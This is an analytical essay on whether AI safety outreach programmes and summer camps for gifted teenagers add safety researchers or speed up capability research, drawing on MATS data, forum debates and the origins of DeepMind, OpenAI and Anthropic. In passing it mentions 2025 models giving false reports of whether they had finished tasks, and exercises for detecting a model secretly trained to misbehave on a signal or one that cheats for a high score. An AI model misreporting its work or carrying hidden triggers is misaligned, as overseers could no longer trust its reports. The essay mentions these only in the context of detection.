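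Some people think this is unfair to applicants, or wasteful if it shuts out a better candidate. How wasteful it is depends on how well organisers can tell candidates apart. After two years, Yale EA had found no evidence that its interview scores predicted which students would become most engaged after its fellowship, though it could check only the students it had admitted. LSE EA, at the London School of Economics, found its scores moderately predictive, although applicants with high marks for writing were less engaged afterwards. A senior researcher rated sixty junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The two who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Rankings seem accurate enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones, but not the thirtieth candidate from the thirty-first.

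Kidd objected to choosing MATS fellows by lottery because they work closely with unpaid senior mentors, who choose whom to take and would not want people picked at random. He also thinks there may be only a few years left before AGI, so no cohort is expendable. The camps have no such mentors, and one student more or less makes little difference to a class of seven, so a lottery would do less harm at SPARC than at MATS.

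### How much could thirty places show?

The main obstacle is numbers. Let *p*₁ be the share of students who would become alignment researchers without the camp, and *p*₂ the share who would with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people in each group. Nobody knows *p*₁ for students like SPARC's. The table supposes that it is 5%.

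| Share with the camp | People needed in each group | Camps needed if lots decide all 30 places | Camps needed if lots decide 15 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 432 | 15 | 29 |
| 15% | 138 | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 73 | 3 | 5 |
| 25% | 47 | 2 | 4 |

A camp that doubled the share of its students who become alignment researchers from 5% to 10% would produce three a year instead of the one or two who would have emerged anyway. Many donors would be delighted with that, but SPARC would have to allocate every place by lottery for fifteen summers to detect it, then wait about six years for the last students to finish their degrees. A trial that began in 2027 would produce its result in about 2047, later than most prominent forecasts for AGI. A trial with a single summer's intake could reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 5% to 31%.

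Several camps could pool their results. SPARC, ESPR and PAIR have about ninety places a year between them, so five summers of a joint lottery could be enough to detect a doubling, though it would show only the camps' average effect. Researchers could also measure earlier outcomes, such as whether students join an AI safety group at university or apply for a research fellowship. That would give an answer within two or three years, but it wouldn't show how many of those students will stay in the field.

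The quickest option is a retrospective study. If SPARC still has its old applications, it could compare the ten students who most narrowly got in with the ten who most narrowly missed at each of the seven camps from 2013 to 2019. That would give seventy people in each group, all now in their twenties or early thirties. Much of their career information is public, and no one would have to be denied a place. A study of this size could detect a rise from 5% to about 20%, but it would be less informative if the organisers' notes do not show who was near the line. A full regression discontinuity analysis would need more people, because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with the score. The organisers would need a proper legal basis for using the files, and preferably consent, since the applicants were mostly minors who submitted their answers for another purpose.

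They should also publish their definition of success beforehand. With only seventy people in each group, reclassifying three or four of them from "AI company" to "alignment research" could change the result. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs would not know who had attended.

Comparing applicants near the admission line can't show how a programme affects the most exceptional students. An organiser from ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses for adults, said that the best three participants in a class of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve put together. Those three were never close to rejection, so a study of borderline applicants would miss whatever the course did for them. The reply was that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its biggest difference to people near the line. Both arguments are plausible, and which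 is right may vary between camps. If most of a camp's value comes from one brilliant researcher every ten years, a trial with thirty places a year could not detect it, and a donor would have to judge from individual histories like Nanda's.

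## How could a programme meant for safety speed up capability research?

From 2018 to 2020, Adam Scholl helped MIRI recruit at its workshops for computer scientists on AI risk. The participant he most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and decided, after talking to him, to work on it. A few months later this person left a job outside machine learning to do capability research at OpenAI, and was still doing it in 2025.

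Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. He still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. But while others find field-building exciting because one conversation can redirect decades of somebody's work, he finds this frightening, because the recruiter barely knows the person and has almost no control over what they do next. He also wonders whether the people easiest to persuade are the most easily confused. Summer camps have the same problem, and their students are younger and further from starting their careers.

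### Jobs in capability research

A student who becomes keen on AI at a camp may take a job making it more powerful. Some people do this for lack of an alternative. Participants in MATS have joked that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job, and recent graduates who care about safety have applied for both kinds of job at once.

In the discussion below his article *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Ryan Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies, though the eight-to-one ratio in the programme's own career data implies a larger share in capability roles of all kinds. One person guessed that university groups produce one capability researcher for every ten to fifty safety researchers, but others thought this too optimistic because most of the students had not yet reached the job market. Nobody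 seems to have published even a rough guess for the summer camps.

Another reply is that the company will fill the post anyway. If a worried student turns down a job at OpenAI, it may go to someone slightly less able and much less concerned about the risks. A product engineer's warning may also be harder to dismiss than one from a member of the safety team, whose job is to raise concerns. This reply is fairly persuasive for an ordinary post, but less so for the students these camps look for, because a company cannot easily replace an exceptional researcher.

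### Skill and confidence are useful anywhere

Agency, skill at estimation and brilliant friends are as useful to a capability researcher as to a safety researcher. Even a programme devoted to safety mostly helps people in ways any employer would value. When MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor.

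If its students go on to ordinary careers, a camp that makes them more productive probably speeds up capability research only slightly. Suppose a camp makes all thirty of its students 5% more productive for life, and three of them would have gone into capability research anyway. The camp has then added the equivalent of 0.15 of a capability researcher, much less than if it had drawn one extra person into the field. It has also made the doctors, mathematicians and safety researchers among its alumni 5% more productive.

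The worry is more serious if confidence and contacts lead someone to found a company, since a company can multiply one person's effect by hundreds. Kidd thinks founders' appetite for risk is somewhat at odds with the caution of people who worry about AI catastrophes. If he is right, the boldest alumni of a camp that encourages boldness may be among the least worried. The camps do at least introduce them to people who take the danger seriously, which an ordinary course for young entrepreneurs would not.

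### Telling teenagers that AI will be powerful

Anyone who warns that AI could end civilisation also implies that it could be the most powerful technology ever built, and some listeners will find that part more interesting. A teacher running an extracurricular course for bright school pupils raised a version of this problem on LessWrong while planning readings to encourage fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds to go into alignment. The teacher feared that a pupil who learned machine learning first might fall in love with it, pick up a few of the safety people's jokes, grant that they had some legitimate concerns, and assume that someone would deal with those later. The teacher thought such a pupil would be very hard to win back, and wanted the readings to prevent this.

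The plan therefore put the arguments about risk before the technical skills, which good courses already taught. It also left out most of the recent developments in machine learning, because the readers would spend four years at university before they could use them.

One critic replied that the outline contained many beliefs and "basically zero skills", and that to a prospective student it would look like "cult indoctrination". The critic advised the teacher to decide what pupils should be able to do by the end and plan backwards from there. Pupils might learn to stop a model from merely memorising its training examples, or to detect a model that somebody had secretly trained to misbehave on a signal. Another reader thought the topics reflected a single, very pessimistic school of thought. The teacher promised to include more caveats and disagreements but kept the order of the topics.

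I think most teachers would agree that the critic had the stronger argument, because a pupil who has never trained a model has to take arguments about models on trust.

But the teacher's fear may still be justified, because neither of them offered evidence about how the order of teaching affects what pupils go on to do.

By 2026 everyone had heard that AI is powerful. A reader told Kidd as early as 2023 that people already knew AI was the best field for money, impact or status. Kidd agreed that MATS was very unlikely to add to the hype, and had begun to advertise more widely partly for that reason. This defence is weaker for the early camps. A camp today does little to convince a student that AI matters, but it may make her much more confident that she could do important work in the field.

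### When safety research helps to sell AI

Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that people who do safety research at AI companies do more harm than good, which would include alumni whom a programme might count as successes. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also make them better products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. This makes chatbots less likely to abuse their users, and it also helped make them worth paying for. Ellen added that research on dangerous abilities can give other engineers ideas, and that a reputation for safety helps a company hire idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

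Whether work counts as safety can depend on fine details. Some start-ups sell AI companies practice environments, which are automatically scored tasks for models to train on. Oliver Habryka gave the example of an environment for navigating Wikipedia. A start-up might present it as a way to reduce made-up facts, but he would call it plain capability work. Another commenter on Kidd's article thought that some environments do reduce risk. The models of 2025 often gave false reports of whether they had finished a task, so a monitor designed to catch dangerous lies would have raised constant false alarms. If training removes the careless lies, deliberate deception is easier to detect.

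80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed, and that a job at a leading AI company can be the best step for some of its readers, even if the job isn't in safety. A more pointed reply is that Ellen's argument implies that the companies should spend less on safety, a conclusion strange enough to need strong evidence. Safety staff may also do good in ways other than research, for example by getting colleagues to take troubling signs seriously.

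Who is right matters because, by Kidd's estimate, about 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, eleven times the share he thought were working on capabilities at the leading ones. Kidd first wrote, by mistake, that 27% were at the leading companies, and Scholl replied that he would be very alarmed by that number in Kidd's position. The corrected figure probably includes people at small firms that do only safety work, to whom Ellen's argument applies less.

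### People who change course

A safety researcher's work and beliefs can also change after she joins an AI company. Ellen points out that if managers want the researcher's help with a product, the researcher must either do the work or lose her job. Long hours among well-paid colleagues may also gradually change what she believes. The company can change too. Safety researchers still considered OpenAI respectable when MIRI ran its workshops, and Kidd accepts that joining some of the companies his alumni now choose may come to look like a mistake.

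Not all drift leads to capability research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks there had left (Nolan, 2025). Others stay in safety but drift towards easier problems that don't matter much, which one critic thinks has happened at MATS. A student who loses interest and becomes a trader has wasted the organisers' effort but hasn't sped up AI.

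People can also move from capabilities to safety. Capability researchers far outnumber safety researchers, so safety would gain a lot if even a small fraction of them switched, and those who heard the arguments at sixteen may be more willing to. This hope is reasonable, but the people who express it have not shown how often such moves happen.

### Does it matter why people join?

In November 2025, Habryka and Kidd argued about whether MATS was already attracting people who did not care about its purpose. Habryka claimed that by the end of the programme half of the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all", and he thought the typical participant had become weaker with each recent cohort. Kidd said that neither claim matched his experience. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and scores on a coding test and ratings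 from mentors had both risen.

This did not reassure Habryka. Machine learning jobs had become some of the best paid in the world, so he would expect many applicants who wanted MATS on their CVs. He would also expect mentors' ratings to rise if more mentors were looking only for technical skill. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments well, regardless of what they knew about AI safety strategy, but he considered this "a feature, not a bug".

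The most useful evidence came from someone who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth programmes and found Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". This person had met people in the later group who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most participants seemed very concerned about it. In a poll during the eighth programme, a significant minority said they had ordered a forthcoming book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. One person's impressions and an informal poll are limited evidence, but they suggest that Habryka exaggerated a real change.

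Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who mentors at MATS, doubted that concern about existential risk was the right thing to look for in technical researchers. He preferred people who deeply want to understand how intelligence works, though he had not seen many at MATS either. Habryka partly agreed, and held his own view less strongly for the field as a whole than for people he would hire.

In a related discussion, one person argued that someone indifferent to the risk can still build good tools for alignment researchers. The reply was that such a person will usually find it more rewarding to help build powerful AI. A training programme can't control what people do after they leave, so its best way to influence them is to select for and encourage the right motives. The summer camps have even less reason to expect those motives, since they select for talent and curiosity and offer a free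 stay among brilliant people.

### Would they have gone into AI anyway?

The most general defence of these programmes is that gifted mathematicians were heading into AI already. Kidd made this case for MATS in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He believed that most participants would have worked in AI anyway, because the median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 21% of participants in the following winter's programme said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside alignment, while 24% said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor.

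The defence is weaker for a school camp, because a sixteen-year-old has not yet made these choices. Neel Nanda, for example, expected to go into finance. If the people he met at ESPR and afterwards had made him excited about AI without convincing him of the danger, capability research might have gained a very able person who would otherwise have worked at a trading firm. The defence has become stronger, though, as more school-leavers consider AI without any encouragement.

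Measuring a camp's effect on capability research also means subtracting the students it moved out of the field. Suppose a camp moves two students from capability research into safety and three others from finance into capability research. Its alumni list would include three capability researchers who entered the field because of the camp, but the field has gained only one person overall.

### Is faster progress harmful?

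All of these worries assume that faster progress in AI is bad, which some people who care about safety doubt. 80,000 Hours guesses that slower progress would be better, other things being equal, but gives several reasons why some kinds of acceleration could be harmless or even useful. People have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety. Careful companies that move fast may keep more reckless ones out of the field. And if companies wait while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, later progress may be more sudden. Ellen replied that the AI companies' own demand drives much of the growth in computing power, and that every company can tell itself it is the careful one.

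*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is open to extraordinary efforts at restraint, but warns that such efforts can do more harm than good. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* cites arguments by Wei Dai, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny for speeding up the capabilities that AI systems would need to help with alignment research. If these arguments are right, one would have to know which capabilities a former student was working on before counting her work as harmful.

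### The break-even rule

Someone who does think that capability research is harmful can weigh it against the safety research a programme produces. Let *s* be the number of safety researchers that the programme adds and *c* the number of capability researchers, counting only people who would not have done that work otherwise. Let *k* be the number of capability researchers whose harm one safety researcher offsets. The programme helps if

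*k* × *s* > *c*.

Estimates of *k* vary widely. In 2023 Kidd thought that one more median MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten more median capability researchers, because most capability researchers worked on things like image generation, which he considered irrelevant, and because safety had more easy discoveries left to make. In a 2026 discussion, a commenter who seems to have been speaking for MATS (the comment mentions "our alumni") put the break-even point for typical new researchers nearer to 100 capability researchers for each safety researcher, but allowed that 10 "isn't crazy". The commenter did not explain the figure of 100.

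One can derive a value for *k* by assuming that safety depends on the ratio of safety research to capability research. If the world has *S* safety researchers and *C* capability researchers, a programme improves the ratio when

(*S* + *s*)/(*C* + *c*) > *S*/*C*,

which simplifies to

(*C*/*S*) × *s* > *c*.

So *k* equals *C*/*S*. With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, *k* is 10. A programme that added 500 people to each side would reduce the imbalance from 10:1 to 7:1, and would count as a success. If safety receives 3% of the world's effort on AI, *k* is about 32.

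This model is questionable because a better ratio may still be too low to prevent a catastrophe, and because some research takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Any number of people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four lines of research that each take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, a programme that brings it forward by two years guarantees failure whatever the value of *k*, even if it also supplies all 900 person-years of shared work.

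### An imaginary class of thirty

A camp of thirty students that added two safety researchers and three capability researchers would help on balance if each safety researcher offset the harm from more than 1.5 capability researchers (*k* > 1.5). Kidd's lowest estimate of *k* is well above that.

Now suppose that the camp also gives each student an extra 0.1% chance of founding an AI company that does as much harm as 1,000 capability researchers. On average this adds

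30 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 30

to *c*, so *k* must now be more than 33/2, or 16.5. By Kidd's 2023 estimates the camp does harm, and by the 2026 estimate of 100 it still does a lot of good.

An equally rare founder on the safety side can reverse the result again. If each student also has an extra 0.1% chance of founding an organisation worth 1,000 safety researchers, *s* rises to 32 and *k* need only exceed 1.03. This assumption is very generous, because such an organisation would be worth nearly as much as the whole safety field of 2025. One worth 100 safety researchers is easier to imagine. The last column of the table gives *k* × *s* − *c* when *k* is 10, where a negative number means the camp does harm.

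| What the camp adds | *s* | *c* | *k* must exceed | Balance if *k* is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary researchers | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | +17 |
| The same, plus a chance of an AI company | 2 | 33 | 16.5 | −13 |
| Both, plus a chance of a safety organisation worth 100 researchers | 5 | 33 | 6.6 | +17 |
| Both, plus a chance of a safety organisation worth 1,000 researchers | 32 | 33 | 1.03 | +287 |

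Guesses about founders affect the result far more than the five ordinary careers do, and experience can rarely correct them. At these odds, a camp has about a 3% chance of producing an AI founder in any one summer and a 36% chance over fifteen summers, which is how long SPARC has been running. An organiser who had never seen a founder emerge could not tell whether the risk per student was 0.1%, 0.2% or zero.

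Kidd knew of only two start-ups with roots in AI safety that sold training environments or data to AI companies, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka expected many more such start-ups within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable. Counting organisations can also mislead, since one hugely successful AI company could have more effect than many small non-profits. Critics have some reason to fear this, given the history of the largest AI companies.

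### What organisers can change

Organisers cannot influence *k*, but they may be able to raise *s* and lower *c*. The order of teaching is the easiest thing to change. PAIR, whose course is mainly technical, could teach the arguments about risk to half its students before the machine learning and to the other half afterwards, then ask them a year later what they were working on. With thirty students a year, this comparison would detect only a very large difference. Until someone runs this test, camps could teach skills that reveal the risks, such as testing whether a model cheats to get a high score. That would answer the LessWrong critic's complaint and might also ease the teacher's fear. ESPR already advertises a class on evaluating AI models.

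Selecting students for their motives is harder. In 2023, MATS tried to deter people who had no strong interest in safety by advertising mainly to people who already knew about AI risk, asking applicants difficult questions about it, and paying much less than they could have earned as interns in industry. By 2026, it ranked applicants for its empirical research track by a score based 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. The score did not include motive, although applicants had described theirs at an earlier stage. MATS has not published a comparison of the later careers of people admitted under the two systems, so it is unclear whether the stricter 2023 system kept anyone out of capability research.

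The participant who had attended MATS twice suggested testing applicants on basic alignment questions without internet access. Someone objected that applicants could easily game the test. Teenagers would have an even stronger incentive to tell adults what they want to hear, and a camp that screened students for the worries about AI that it considers correct would deserve some of the suspicion that the LessWrong teacher faced. The camp might do better to look for signs that a student cares about other people, though there is no evidence that this predicts who will work on safety.

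There is more reason to think that speakers matter. Asya Bergal suggests in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that events change people's careers partly by letting newcomers talk to professionals, ideally one to one. Max Nadeau, for example, went to a workshop in the Bay Area in 2022, planning to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching job at a machine-learning course run by Redwood Research, so he stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship. Presumably a recruiter from a company that builds powerful AI can have the same effect. SPARC's guests in 2026 included people from Anthropic, so its organisers may want to choose speakers as carefully as classes and tell students what each speaker's employer has to gain.

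Sponsors may also influence where students go to work. One commenter on field-building would judge a programme by whether it sends people to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on, or to places that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power themselves. A trading firm is hardly a good destination by this standard, but a student who works for one is probably not building more powerful AI models, so an AI company would be a riskier sponsor. No study seems to have measured how either kind of sponsor affects what students do later.

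Staying in touch with alumni after the camp may do the most to reduce drift, since it gives them somebody to ask when safety jobs are scarce. The evidence is a set of personal accounts that Bergal picked. Marius Hobbhahn told her that grants had removed his worries about money and a stable career, leaving him "no excuse" not to work on safety. Gabe said older students at Harvard kept prompting him to apply for things and made sure he "didn't get lost along the way". He now works on alignment at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours would probably consider that a success, but Ellen would not.

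## Did earlier AI safety outreach help to start the AI race?

There is some precedent for the fear that one founder could outweigh hundreds of ordinary careers. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have roots among people who worried about AI, and all three now compete to build more powerful models. This is the best evidence critics of field-building have, because it suggests that people who set out to make AI safer helped start the race to build it.

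No school programme founded any of these companies. DeepMind began in 2010, two years before SPARC's first camp. Someone who attended that camp at seventeen was about twenty when OpenAI launched in December 2015. Experienced staff from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. The history is still relevant to the camps because the camps developed in the same circles. Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who are both part of that history, also taught at SPARC.

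### DeepMind's first investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, commented on LessWrong in its early days and gave talks warning about AGI before the company existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel co-hosted with MIRI. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot. Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. Thiel invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also gave money to MIRI.

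Yudkowsky later became the best-known person predicting that AI will cause human extinction, but when he helped an AI company to find money, his circle did not oppose building AGI. Wei Dai, an early LessWrong member, says that MIRI spent years planning to build a self-improving but friendly AI itself with a small team, a plan he criticised at the time.

Yudkowsky's introduction helps explain some of DeepMind's early funding, but it explains less about why the company exists, since Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI. Mallaby also says that Luke Nosek, rather than Thiel, drove the first investment by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. But hardly any investors took AGI seriously in 2010, so meeting one who did mattered far more than it would today. DeepMind might have started more slowly without Yudkowsky, but nobody can say by how much.

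### OpenAI's motives and money

Fear of AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable, and the Future of Life Institute's conferences brought famous people, including Elon Musk, together with researchers who took AGI seriously. (Musk's donation to the institute paid for most of its 2015 grants, including $90,000 for SPARC.) In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly build AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. DeepMind, which also had links to the safety movement, was therefore part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

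Not everyone believes Altman meant it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, once attributed OpenAI's founding to Silicon Valley's love of quick action, but now thinks a desire for power explains it better. Even if he is right about Altman, the warnings gave OpenAI a cause that could attract Musk's money and idealistic researchers.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant.

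Ngo calculates that Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. It would have been only 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI's backers had pledged, but according to TechCrunch they gave only about $133 million. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million that year, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI.

The grant didn't create OpenAI, which was already more than a year old when the grant was made. The money was also replaceable by 2019, when Microsoft invested a billion dollars. The grant's main effect may have been on OpenAI's reputation. Ngo thinks that OpenAI's standing as an authority on alignment depended on the respected people who associated with it, and that without them the rest of the field could have disowned its approach more easily.

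### Anthropic's closer ties

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity" and has since fallen out with the movement that helped to create it. Amodei and the other founders came from OpenAI. In a Fortune profile, Amodei recalls two ideas behind the venture: that models would keep improving almost without limit as people put more computing power into them, and that scaling was not enough, because the models also needed alignment or safety work.

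Much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to effective altruism. Tallinn led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the next round of $580 million a year later.

Anthropic probably would not exist without the safety movement, but its founders might still have built powerful models elsewhere, as they were already doing at OpenAI. The movement may therefore have done much more to create the company than to increase the total amount of capability research. Competition between the companies is a separate harm. Ngo points out that Amodei's work at OpenAI helped to create the race that Anthropic now says it must win for safety's sake.

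The three companies that critics often count separately have linked origins. OpenAI was a reaction to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic broke away from OpenAI. If DeepMind would have found funding without Yudkowsky's introduction, much of what followed would probably have happened anyway. If his introduction was decisive, the movement bears some responsibility for all three companies.

### How alignment research helped to make chatbots

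Ngo makes the fullest case against the movement in a series of retrospectives from 2026. The first is about founders and funders. In the second, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that alignment researchers inside the three companies did much of the work that made modern AI so powerful.

Around 2018, Christiano and others were looking for ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their practical work began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI applied RLHF to language models and produced InstructGPT. Human raters preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

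Amodei pushed OpenAI to build much larger models. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted one strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company.

Schulman worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, because a model that can check facts may be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

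At DeepMind, Hassabis doubted that a machine could learn enough from language alone. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had come from OpenAI, helped to change the company's course. In 2020 he and a colleague started its first large language model, Gopher, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis admitted that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

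Anthropic's first paper took the same approach a step further. Its researchers built a general language assistant in order to have something to align.

Christiano has defended his part in this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it just to imitate good conversations. He also worried about an overhang, the sudden leap that may follow if careful researchers hold back while chips and knowledge accumulate.

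Ngo replies that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF, behaved so erratically that the method must have mattered. His more general complaint about overhangs is that people in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other shortage would hold AI back. Eventually, he argues, almost every shortage had someone in AI safety trying to relieve it.

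There is strong evidence that alignment researchers did this work, but it is much less certain whether others would soon have done it. Google researchers with no particular link to the safety movement invented the transformer, the design behind all these language models, and Ngo credits OpenAI's first GPT mainly to Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. But he has a good answer to the argument that a rival would have built ChatGPT anyway, which is that the most likely rivals also employed people who said they were working on alignment and who used the same argument as an excuse.

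Under the counterfactual test, neither rival would be to blame, just as neither of two programmes may get credit when either alone would have been enough. Ngo holds both rivals responsible. He wants people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone in a similar position, so they could not justify joining a race by arguing that one more competitor changes nothing.

He does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world. He mainly argues that people who keep producing the opposite of what they promised should not have great power, and that their friends were too afraid or too charitable to say so. One of his readers was not convinced that anyone had made a mistake, arguing that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment and that telling people AGI matters was always going to make some of them race towards it. There may have been no route that balanced the two better.

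Very little of this criticism concerns teenagers. Ngo objects to courting investors, founders and prestigious academics. He thinks Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which reached many bright adolescents, was much better at recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment. A camp can resemble either kind of outreach. SPARC gives students time to argue about ideas but also introduces them to impressive people from powerful companies.

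### The closure of the Lightcone offices

Doubts like these had already led Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure to close a large field-building project in March 2023. The project provided offices in Berkeley where people working on AI safety could meet, and it cost about $3 million to run in 2022.

Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace were no longer confident that the people they were bringing together did more good than harm. One of Habryka's worries was Anthropic, whose plan, as he understood it, was for careful people to do a lot of capability research to gain influence for when AI became dangerous. Outsiders would have to trust the company's leaders, and after FTX collapsed a few months earlier, he had little faith in his ability to judge such people. One reader from outside the field found it chilling that somebody so central was unsure whether his work helped.

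The closure shows that at least some insiders took the danger seriously enough to give up a project they had spent millions on, but it provides no independent evidence that the offices did harm. Lightcone also continued field-building. It had recently bought a run-down hotel with a loan of about $16 million from Tallinn, and was turning it into a place for retreats, offices and community events.

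### Who gets the credit and who gets the blame?

The same question came up in March 2026 in a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One participant wrote that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, "loosely construed", the result of capacity-building by people worried about existential risk. The participant said that this work has probably been strongly harmful so far if the three foundings are counted, but that it was not clear they should be.

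Habryka found the conclusion plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The safety movement has a long public record of worrying about AI and trying to solve the problem for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places the world can turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh all the acceleration from the three companies.

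His main complaint, however, was that some field-building undermines what other field-building has achieved, so he thought some projects were predictably very good and others predictably very bad. An overall total would hide this difference.

Bergal had heard versions of the argument before and was not persuaded, for reasons close to Habryka's. She thought the world would have been worse off overall without the movement. AI might have arrived somewhat later, but she did not believe society would have used the extra time well, and people would have faced the risks "more blindly". She also expected future acceleration to be much smaller than any in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from people unconnected with catastrophic risk. She wrote that for most programmes, the balance between safety talent gained and capabilities accelerated would look "extremely favorable".

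Her argument about time has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that without any outreach a certain number of people would have prepared for AGI over *Y* years. Outreach multiplies their number by *m*, but it also brings AGI forward by *T* years. The total amount of preparation increases if

*m*(*Y* − *T*) > *Y*, or equivalently *T* < *Y*(1 − 1/*m*).

If *Y* is 20 and *m* is 4, outreach was a net benefit unless it brought AGI forward by more than fifteen years. Even the harshest critics rarely suggest an effect that large.

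This calculation leaves out research that has to be done in sequence and everyone who is not a specialist. Governments and courts need time to adapt, and they may not adapt four times as fast just because four times as many researchers are writing papers. Those who value slow institutional change should therefore count each lost year as a greater loss than Bergal does.

The outreach did have benefits. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the safety field's growth to excitement about language models, but thinks the field would have grown far less without active field-building. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Executives may be more willing to do this if they have heard the arguments about extinction for a decade.

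They may also keep racing. Jacob Coxon resigned that same month after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Bergal is not a neutral judge, since she funds field-building and her employer made the $30 million grant to OpenAI. But her original article openly acknowledges some of the failures, counting Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial negatives.

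Habryka's rule of counting benefits and costs equally broadly is sound, but it cannot settle which are greater. Both could be enormous, and a small error in either estimate would then reverse the answer.

### What has changed since 2010

Bergal is very probably right that, for ordinary recruits, the future will differ from the past. When the field was tiny, few people believed in AGI and little money was available from those who did, so an introduction or a medium-sized grant could change a company's prospects.

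That scarcity is gone. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI would have been less than 0.04% of that sum. According to a figure Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A camp that sends three more mathematicians to companies this large hardly changes how fast they develop AI.

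Original ideas may still be scarce. One critic distinguishes people who think for themselves about advanced AI from people who follow respectable opinion. Many machine-learning researchers now talk about AGI because their colleagues do, and the critic expects them to be less inventive about what comes next. Anthropic's staff took the idea of self-improving AI more seriously than most of their competitors did, which may have helped the company catch up from far behind. If the critic is right, the independent thinkers whom a camp tries hardest to find are also the people most able to speed up AI.

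Bergal's judgement was about most programmes, so it could be consistent with the danger from founders. If 999 of a programme's 1,000 alumni each do one unit of good, and the other founds a company that does 2,000 units of harm, the programme does 1,001 units of net harm. A survey of 100 alumni chosen at random would miss the founder nine times out of ten, and the results would look excellent. The eight-to-one ratio of safety to capability jobs among MATS alumni has the same weakness, because it counts a founder as one job.

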